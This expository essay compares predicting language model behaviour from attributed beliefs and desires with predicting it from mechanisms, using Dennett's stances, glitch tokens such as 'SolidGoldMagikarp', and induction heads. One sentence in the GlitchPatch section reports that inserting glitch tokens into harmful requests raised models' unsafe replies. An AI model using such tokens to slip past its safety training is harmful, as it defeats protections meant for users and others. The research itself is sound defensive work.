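# Predicting language model behavior from mechanisms and from attributed beliefs and desires

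## Two ways to predict what a language model will do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People who build, study and use these systems often want to predict what one will write or how it will use its tools.

People can predict what a language model will do the way they predict each other. For example, a user corrects a chatbot and expects an apology, reasoning that it wants to be helpful and now knows it was wrong. In this method, called belief-desire attribution or mental-state prediction, the user assumes that the system acts sensibly on certain beliefs and desires, and works out what a sensible agent would do. A researcher can instead make a mechanistic forecast by finding the internal parts that produce some behavior and inferring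 from them what the model will do with an input nobody has tried yet. The forecast may start from the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text) or its architecture.

Which method works better depends partly on the facts of each case and partly on what counts as having predicted something.

### Dennett's three stances

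The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) compares belief-desire prediction with two alternatives, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but far too difficult to do, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. The player could instead take the design stance, which means ignoring the materials and predicting the move from the program, on the assumption that every functional part works as it should. These parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates strategies. Finally, the player could take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move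 and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett thought this was a human player's best hope against the strongest chess programs of the day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) breaks an intentional prediction into steps. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. None of these steps requires looking inside the system. Dennett's working rule is to assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system acquired it. Suppose a user pastes a French email into a chatbot and asks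 what it says. The user can quickly predict an English summary, without knowing anything about computing, because the chatbot has the email and the question and its purpose is to give users what they ask for.

Prediction from the intentional stance rests on two assumptions, which Dennett stated for a chess computer: the machine works as designed, and the design is optimal, so the machine will pick the most rational move. Either assumption can be false. The predictor may also be wrong about what information the system has or be worse at chess than the machine, and the goals may not single out one best action. A design flaw can also produce behavior that nobody could have foreseen from the intentional stance, because from that stance one can predict only what a well-designed system would do.

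How people respond to a failed prediction matters when comparing the two methods. When a prediction from beliefs and desires fails, people rarely give up at once on the assumption that the system is rational. Dennett observes that they first adjust the information they attribute to it (he must not have heard, or must not know English) or the weight they give its goals. They stop expecting beliefs, desires and actions to fit together only when the exceptions pile up. They then fall back on the design stance, predicting that the system will give a certain output for a certain input because it is built that way. If the parts stop working, they have to predict from physics. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from the setting on its face, but Dennett says one reverts to physics if the clock is full of liquid helium.

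Dennett did not regard the retreat to the design stance as a defeat. An explanation that stops at beliefs and desires takes the system's intelligence for granted. He compared this to a loan that a theory must eventually repay by showing how parts with no intelligence of their own produce that intelligence. So a successful prediction from beliefs and desires is not evidence for any particular account of a system's internal workings. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would win but learn nothing about how mathematicians multiply, since the bet would be just as good on any Martians able to hold a conversation. Likewise, a chatbot's answer of thirty-five does not show how the chatbot multiplies.

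The intentional stance is also coarse. Dennett concedes that we cannot use it to predict a stock trader's exact orders or the exact words of a politician's speech, though we may well be able to predict that this trader will not buy utilities today. In chess, it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. He considers this coarseness a strength. In his example, a Martian physicist can compute the path of every particle, while an Earthling overhears a Mrs. Gardner on the telephone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the braking at every intersection, but the Earthling can ignore it because the plan would work in almost any traffic.

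A prediction from attributed beliefs and desires nearly always describes only the gist of a chatbot's reply, even though the reply is an exact sequence of words. A mechanistic prediction may concern a single word. Comparing only how often each method is right would therefore favor whichever made the vaguer predictions.

Correct predictions from attributed beliefs and desires are worthless if we chose those beliefs and desires to fit behavior we already expected. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This attribution always predicts correctly that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already.

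Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares choosing a stance to choosing how to bet. Jones bets on a simple pattern and expects many misses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and misses less often, but has to work much harder on each bet. Both can get rich. Dennett's extreme example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A big enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess. Someone who recognizes it as a chess player can predict what the grid will do by looking for White's best move, instead of computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. The full computation is always right, while the chess prediction fails if the program plays badly or if stray debris drifts in and breaks the machine. In a footnote, Dennett says that physical predictions trump design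 predictions, which trump intentional ones, but that the more powerful methods are less portable and usually require an unbearable amount of computation.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a language model, which is the equivalent of computing the grid cell by cell, but this observes the model's behavior rather than predicting it. A useful mechanistic forecast must take less computation than running the model, and must cover inputs that nobody has run. Such a forecast mostly resembles Dennett's design stance, except that training, not an engineer, produced the parts, and researchers have to discover what they do. When it predicts a fault, it does what Dennett used the physical stance for.

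Some design-stance predictions are simpler and don't require examining the model's internals. For example, we might predict that a model will refuse a request for malware because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Predictions like this often match those based on beliefs and desires, such as predicting a refusal because the model "doesn't want to cause harm". When both predictions are correct, the result doesn't favor either method.

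### Whether mental words fit a language model

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, wants people to be more wary of describing language models in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast public body of English text. In his view, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme, where someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

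Shanahan accepts the intentional stance as shorthand. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes it literally. The shorthand is much easier to take literally when it describes a language model, and people who do so credit the system with capacities it lacks. Shanahan leaves open whether a system built on a language model could ever deserve description in terms of beliefs. But he argues that we should look at how these systems work before choosing words to describe them, because they are built so differently from people yet often behave like them.

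In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein think the question deserves a proper investigation and already has a partial answer. They ask whether the system has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. For representation, they consider five conditions proposed by philosophers. The internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of the things they represent, and arise from some process of selection. They find strong evidence for all five. They also note that representing some physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook, so the training objective by itself does not show that a model has only word statistics.

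They reach no verdict on action. Programs that use a language model to carry out long coding tasks break a goal into subgoals, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, which is natural to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But the goals come from the user's prompt, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and several layers of training and instruction influence the behavior with no clear order of priority. If an agent's apparent goals are really a patchwork, there may be no coherent set of desires to attribute.

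One can predict a model's behavior without resolving much of this dispute. Dennett pointed out that the calculation for the chess computer is the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or of "Intentional whatnots". But Shanahan's caution does matter for prediction in one respect. A person who knows a fact can normally check it, defend it and recognize it in other words. Someone who hears that a model "knows" the same fact will tend to expect those abilities too, and each expectation is a separate prediction that may fail. Goldstein and Levinstein's patchwork worry also matters for prediction, because desires that vary with a prompt's wording are a poor basis for predicting how the model will respond to the next prompt.

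### The network and the Assistant

"The model believes" is ambiguous because "the model" can mean either the network, which computes probabilities for the next piece of text, or the character that the user seems to be talking to. Shanahan shows how much the two can differ with an imaginary question-answering system called BOT. If a user gives a bare network the words "What country is to the south of Rwanda?", an answer may not be the most likely continuation, because text rarely has a question followed directly by its answer. The developer therefore puts a hidden passage before the question. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and gives a couple of sample exchanges, which make an answer the most likely continuation.

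A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a network can simulate in text. Developers of chat models now train the network to enact one persona, the Assistant, rather than relying on a hidden preamble alone. According to a hypothesis called the persona selection model, this training selects among characters the network could already play. Attributing a desire to the Assistant and attributing one to the network lead to different predictions. If we assume the Assistant wants to be helpful, we predict an answer about Rwanda. If we assume instead that the network aims at a plausible continuation, we predict an answer only where the surrounding text makes one plausible, and we expect a different preamble to bring out a different character. To evaluate a claim that belief-desire prediction has failed on a language model, we therefore need to know whether the beliefs were attributed to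 the Assistant or to the network.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, while questions about action are about the chatbot built on top of it. They still move freely between the model and the chatbot, because the chatbot's words are samples from the model.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

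Predicting a model's behavior from its mechanisms requires a little more background. Most modern language models are transformers, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. In "The cat sat on the", the embedding for "cat" doesn't depend on the "The" before it.

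These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them. The list for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. By the later layers, the hidden state at "sat" may carry the information that a cat is doing the sitting.

Information gets from one position to another through attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. From the hidden state at each position a head computes three shorter lists, known as a query, a key and a value. To settle how much the current position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head multiplies the query at $i$ by the key at $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The higher this score, the better the match. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

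$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The head's result at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d}$, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every weight is positive and the weights sum to one, so a head must distribute a total weight of one across these positions even when no earlier token is relevant.

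After attention, the layer's second component, the multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax again converts the scores into probabilities, high for "mat" and very low for "aardvark". The system picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Because the pick is normally partly random, many predictions about a model are predictions about how often it will do something, and a single reply seldom refutes them.

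Training sets the weights in two main phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model existing text and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The Assistant comes largely from fine-tuning.

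### Tools for reading a model's interior

The numbers in a transformer are unlabeled, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, look for features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that represents something recognizable, such as a rhyme sound or a character trait. The further a hidden state extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

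Researchers can look for a specific feature by training a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to predict some fact from the model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

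When researchers do not know what to look for, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and a person or another model must then work out what, if anything, it stands for.

A probe can mislead because it may find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024, preprint) give the example of Othello-GPT, where a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of the game from its own training, and compute the board state itself. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers edit the activations so that a black square reads as blank, and check whether the model's next move changes as it should.

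Ablation and steering are interventions of this type. In ablation, researchers remove or neutralize a component, such as by replacing its output with zeros or with its average, and see what changes. In steering, they add or subtract a feature while the model runs, changing the hidden state $h$ to $h + cv$, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $c$ is a chosen strength. Both techniques provide evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot provide.

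Even a causal finding may leave most of a model's behavior unpredicted. Goldstein and Levinstein report that some researchers think Othello-GPT uses thousands of one-off rules, rather than a few general ones, to choose a move from the board position. Someone who knew only that the model tracks the board could still be unable to predict which move it will favor.

### Four questions for every case

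Comparing the two methods on a particular behavior requires knowing what belief-desire attribution would have led one to expect, what the mechanism implied, what happened, and whether the forecast came before the observation.

Few people write down a belief-desire forecast before trying a prompt, so someone usually has to reconstruct the expectation after seeing the outcome. A person sympathetic to the approach can always find a belief that makes the behavior sensible, as with the lectern, and a critic can attribute a naive theory that no experienced user holds. A fair reconstruction specifies whether the agent is the network or the Assistant, and gives it only the beliefs and desires that someone would have attributed to it beforehand.

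A claim about a mechanism also has to be made specific before it can predict behavior. "This head copies earlier tokens" describes one part of the model. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to add what the model will output as a result, on which inputs and how often. That step usually requires assuming that the rest of the network will not override the head. A count over many runs is stronger evidence of what the model did than a striking transcript.

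An advance forecast is one that somebody stated before knowing the outcome, while an after-the-fact explanation is fitted to behavior already on record. The two are easy to confuse when the account is mechanistic, because a finished model's weights settle the probabilities it will assign to any text, and any later surprise can therefore be described as something the mechanism implied all along. A mechanism can exist in the weights for years before anyone uses it to predict anything. Often researchers notice a strange behavior, look for the parts responsible, and publish the behavior and mechanism together. Their account may be correct in every detail and may support good forecasts about the next model, but it is still an after-the-fact explanation of the behavior they first noticed.

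## Glitch tokens and the strings a model cannot repeat

Some tokens, called glitch tokens, make a language model fail at tasks as easy as repeating a word. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described the best-known case. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably replied "distribute".

If we attribute beliefs and desires to the Assistant, we would expect it to repeat a string when asked. It would want to do what the user asks, the string is in the prompt, and repeating a string doesn't require knowing what it means. Attributing to the network the aim of predicting text leads to the same forecast, because in ordinary text a request to repeat a word is usually followed by that word.

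### How a vocabulary comes to contain untrained tokens

Developers build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, separately from the model, and often from a smaller and different collection of text than the model is trained on. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in the collection, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this, treating each joined pair as one unit, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

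A string may be common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the text that later trains the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document, which repeats dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. The merging procedure also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. For example, it created "TheNitrome" while building the token "TheNitromeFan", a username. The tokenizer rarely outputs the fragment because "Fan" nearly always comes next, so it uses the longer token instead.

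Training then starts with arbitrary numbers in every token's embedding. In most models, a training step adjusts a token's embedding only if the token occurs in that step's text. The embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its starting values, or shrinks toward zero if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that slightly shrinks weights at each step. Either way, the embedding holds no information about what the string means or how to spell it.

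The output side behaves differently. The model has an output embedding $u_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's score is $u_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the output embedding by

$$\Delta u_v = -\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ really was the next token and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that never occurs, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step pushes its output embedding away from the current hidden state. All the unused tokens receive similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction, which gives them very low scores everywhere.

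When a prompt contains such a token, the model starts from an embedding that its later layers never learned to use. Even if some component passed along which token it was, the model would still have to output a token whose probability training had lowered at every step. It could in principle spell the string using smaller tokens, but the embedding contains no information about the letters. We should therefore expect the model to fail to repeat the string, though we can't predict from the mechanism what it will write instead.

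### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while developing a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this work, they sorted token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each center to see what the cluster had in common. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest embeddings.

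Rumbelow and Watkins then searched the web for the strings, found nothing substantial, and asked ChatGPT about them because they were curious where the strings came from. They first saw the strange replies at that point. They had already found the odd embeddings, but nobody had used them to predict the odd behavior. After seeing the behavior, they suggested in 2023 that the tokens had hardly appeared in training. They called this a possible and partial explanation, and admitted that they had no good argument for why such tokens would sit near the average.

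They then asked a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions to repeat each token in the vocabulary. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picked its most likely token. GPT-3 repeated the vast majority. They gave the few thousand suspects to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which narrowed the suspects to 374. They classed about 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". Belief-desire attribution accounts well for these errors, since a helpful person might also complete what looks like a cut-off word.

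When asked to repeat the other 133 or so tokens, GPT-3 gave stranger replies, including "I can't hear you", "You are a banana" and "You're a jerk", as well as unrelated words and long strings of spelled-out nonsense.

Someone who predicted correct repetition every time would have been right about nearly every token in the vocabulary. A mechanistic forecast can improve on this only by identifying the tokens the model fails to repeat.

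### Forecasting the failures from the weights

Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, used the 2023 explanation to make a forecast of this kind. They set aside tokens they could not test fairly, such as character fragments that do not form readable text and tokens that the tokenizer never outputs. They then ranked the rest by how untrained each one looked.

For models with separate input and output embeddings, their indicator is simply the length of the input embedding, with the shortest ones the most suspect. Some models use one set of embeddings for both purposes, so the pushes on the output side move the input embeddings too. For these models, Land and Bartolo took tokens that they knew to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and averaged their output embeddings into a reference $u_{\text{ref}}$. They then computed for each token $i$ the cosine distance

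$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

which is zero when the token's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the reference. The smaller the distance, the more suspect the token.

Land and Bartolo tested the most suspect 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and shows nineteen copies of the string before asking for another. The second asks an assistant what the string means, after an example in which the assistant quotes the string it was asked about. The third writes the string over and over and lets the model continue. The model generated three tokens for each prompt, and they confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% at all nine positions.

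The share of suspects that they confirmed varied widely between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 | 5.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 8.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 15.6% |
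| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

The share can be low even when the ranking is good. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer was built from the same collection of text used to train the model, so the model had few untrained tokens, and healthy ones filled the rest of the 2% quota.

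OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data, allows a better check. Land and Bartolo ran the repetition prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. The model failed to repeat 191 of them, including 175 of the 993 that indicators computed from its weights had ranked as most suspect. It failed on about one in six of the suspect tokens, compared with roughly one in three thousand of the others. The indicators also tracked how often each token occurred in the training text, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

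GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo found more under-trained tokens in GPT-J overall, and they think this is probably because its training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

The approach partly extends to closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot read. Land and Bartolo took strings that failed in open models and tested them on closed models with the same tokenizer. They disguised the strings as passwords in Python code that the model had to reformat without changing. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. For Claude 2.1, they looked for candidate fragments among long tokens contained in even longer ones, and confirmed that some were problematic. None of these caused failures in the Claude 3 models, which appear to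 use a different tokenizer.

These forecasts require some knowledge of how developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the length of an input embedding was not a useful indicator for that model. Land and Bartolo describe the link between indicator and behavior as noisy, and some tokens that passed their strict test can still cause errors. The ranking also can't be used to predict that a model will answer "distribute" rather than "reception".

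### Broader counts

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported many more glitch tokens, 7,895. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Between them, the models use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if a model failed any of these tasks.

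This definition covers much more than untrained tokens. One recorded failure is GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, which would have been easy to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to the model. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens make up over 2% of the tokens in three widely used collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. Tokens that common can hardly all be strings that were nearly absent from the models' training data.

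Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space, and they used this finding to build a detector, GlitchHunter. It links each token to its fifty nearest neighbors, divides the network into clusters, and prompts the model with a small sample from each cluster. It keeps the clusters where the model fails and repeats the process on them until the set stops shrinking. On average across eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens, and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens. It took about 72 minutes per model, compared with about six hours for testing every token. Because GlitchHunter uses both the weights and observed behavior, its success is weaker evidence for purely mechanistic forecasts than the OLMo check. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists a more recent detector, GlitchMiner, which uses gradients (the quantities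 that guide training) to search for tokens a model cannot repeat.

### Does the model misread the word?

A defender of belief-desire attribution can still assume that ChatGPT is cooperative and revise the assumption about what it perceives. On this account, ChatGPT wants to repeat the word but misreads it, much as a person might mishear an unfamiliar name. Dennett observed that people usually try this kind of revision first.

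The repair fits many of the replies, such as "I can't hear you", which is what a person would say. Someone who misreads a word also can't tell that their copy is wrong, and Land and Bartolo found that the older OpenAI models often could not distinguish the original strings from their own incorrect versions. One closed model's reply included a warning that the second and third passwords were identical to the first, although they were different strings. The repair fits insults such as "You're a jerk" less well, because people seldom respond that way when they mishear a name.

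The main weakness of the misreading explanation is that it doesn't predict which words will fail. Some glitch tokens are long, rare or strange-looking, as the explanation would suggest, but Li and colleagues give an example in which removing a single space caused the failure. The OpenAI model Text-Davinci-003 answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they deleted the space before the name, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model talked about curry dishes. A human reader would find both versions equally legible. The look of "SolidGoldMagikarp" also doesn't explain why it fails the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

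One could extend the repair by saying that the model perceives tokens instead of letters, and misperceives tokens that were rare in its training. This version picks out roughly the right words, but only by using facts about the tokenizer and the training data. The attributed desire to cooperate supports only the prediction that the model will repeat all the other words, which the original version already included.

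### The same text, divided differently

A stricter test keeps the text fixed and changes only how it is split into tokens. The tokenizer normally splits a given string in one way, but an engineer can feed the model a different sequence of tokens that spells exactly the same text. The user's request and the beliefs and desires attributed to the Assistant stay the same, so someone predicting from those beliefs and desires would expect the same reply. But if a poorly trained token causes the failure, replacing it with well-trained tokens should often fix the problem.

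Tang and colleagues tried this on ten open models from six tokenizer families. They gave each model every token in its vocabulary to repeat, spell and count, and labeled a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. The simplest repair is to undo the tokenizer's last merge, so that the model receives the string as two smaller parts. In the three models where they compared fixed rules of this kind, undoing the last merge repaired 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens. Splitting the strings into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%, but fewer when they limited how many tokens a replacement could add.

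Their own method, GlitchPatch, chooses how to split each glitch token separately. It limits the candidates to splits made entirely of tokens that passed all three tasks, estimates how reliable the pieces and their neighbors are, and tests up to eight of the most promising splits in full prompts. It then confirms the best one with differently worded prompts. Across the ten models, it fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens (range 80.50% to 91.04%) without changing the weights. By design, it left all other tokens alone.

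The 85% figure is strong evidence that most of these failures are caused by how the strings are split into tokens. It doesn't measure how often a mechanistic forecast would succeed, because GlitchPatch chose its splits by observing the model's behavior. Someone who predicted only that smaller pieces would fix the failure would have been right about half the time or less.

Smaller pieces might also make letters easier to count, even when the original token was well trained. On average, about 22% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting task, but GlitchPatch fixed 82.24% of the tokens that failed repetition. Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models to copy sentences containing them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.7% with GlitchPatch. When they put glitch tokens into harmful requests to three models, the models gave unsafe replies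 to 23.4% of the requests with the usual tokenization and 6.1% with GlitchPatch.

Changing how a word is divided into tokens can also break a word that worked before. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, and the tokenizer builds it on the way to "Infrastructure", a token the model handles normally. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces, and the model failed at least one of the tasks. Deleting the merges behind all the glitch tokens broke 6.48% of Qwen's normal tokens and 9.73% of those in a Llama model. Treating the model as a speaker who misreads certain words does not predict this, because a speaker who can read "Infrastructure" should still be able to read it the next time. Under-training alone doesn't clearly predict it either, because one would have to know how well the model handles those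 three pieces in that order.

### Glitch tokens in current models

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched to handle the famous strings. But new tokenizers bring new glitch tokens. GPT-4o came with a larger vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in it too, including phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

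All ten models that Tang and colleagues tested still have glitch tokens, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.86% and 19.50% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, but they used a very different test. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B with prompts that nearly give the model the answer. Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 tokens that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat after one plain request. Many of these failures probably have causes other than a lack of training.

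The evidence on the leading closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on posts by individual users, including a bug report about GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly. These posts can't show how many tokens are affected or whether under-training is the cause.

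## Induction heads and copying from the context

Language models are usually good at copying text from earlier in the prompt, except when it contains glitch tokens. They do much of this with induction heads, which are attention heads that respond to a repeated token by raising the probability of the token that followed it earlier. This is useful because text is so repetitive. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in one popular training collection appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

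Both methods predict ordinary repetition equally well. Given the prompt "milk, eggs, flour, milk, eggs,", we would predict "flour" next if we assumed that the Assistant wants to continue the user's list, or that the network aims at plausible text. Knowing about induction heads helps only where the two methods disagree, such as when researchers remove some of the heads or the prompt contains wrong answers.

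### How two heads copy a sequence

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read a second "Mrs".

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The hidden state at "Dursley" then records that the token before it was "Mrs". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches the keys of positions that come straight after a "Mrs", so the head gives "Dursley" most of its attention weight. The value at that position carries the identity of "Dursley", and the head's output raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. The procedure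 is the same for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

A standard one-layer model can't do this. A head scores a pair of positions using only the hidden states at those two positions. Before the first layer, the hidden state at "Dursley" contains no information about the "Mrs" before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" therefore have no information in common to match on. We should therefore expect one-layer models to be much worse at exploiting repetition. Someone who attributes the aim of predicting text to every network might expect a deeper model to do somewhat better overall, but would have no reason to expect this ability to need a second layer.

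A different circuit can produce the same behavior. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head copies the position of the first "Mrs" to the second one, and the induction head then attends to the token right after the first "Mrs".

### A random sequence, repeated

Researchers look for induction heads with random tokens, so that knowledge of language can't help. Take five random tokens and repeat them once: A B C D E A B C D E. At position 6, the second A, an induction head should attend to position 2, where B followed the first A. At position 7 it should attend to position 3, and so on. The induction score is the average attention weight that a head puts on these targets. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use this average for a sequence of $N$ tokens that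 appears twice:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. In the example $N$ is 5 and the sum covers positions 6 to 9. If the weights on the four targets are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, the score is 0.9. In eight small models, Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head.

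We can also use the rule to estimate roughly how well the model should predict each token. Researchers measure this by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average a loss below $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ on the first half. The loss on the second A is about as high, because the model has no evidence that a repeat is about to begin. If the model then gives each of the other four tokens a probability of 90%, its loss on each is about 0.1, and the second half averages about 2.2. With a thousand tokens in each half, the second-half average falls to about 0.12, because only the first of those thousand tokens is unpredictable.

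A person would probably notice the repeat after two or three tokens and guess the rest, and could expect the network to do the same. So even here, attributing the aim of prediction to the network gives the right general answer. The induction rule is more specific. It applies from the first repeated token, works on nonsense as well as on words, and identifies the heads whose removal should stop the copying. (Models can still fail to repeat a single word many times, which involves attention sinks.)

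### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained 34 transformers and saved snapshots during training. They studied in-context learning, which they defined as a model's improvement at predicting tokens as it gets more context. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

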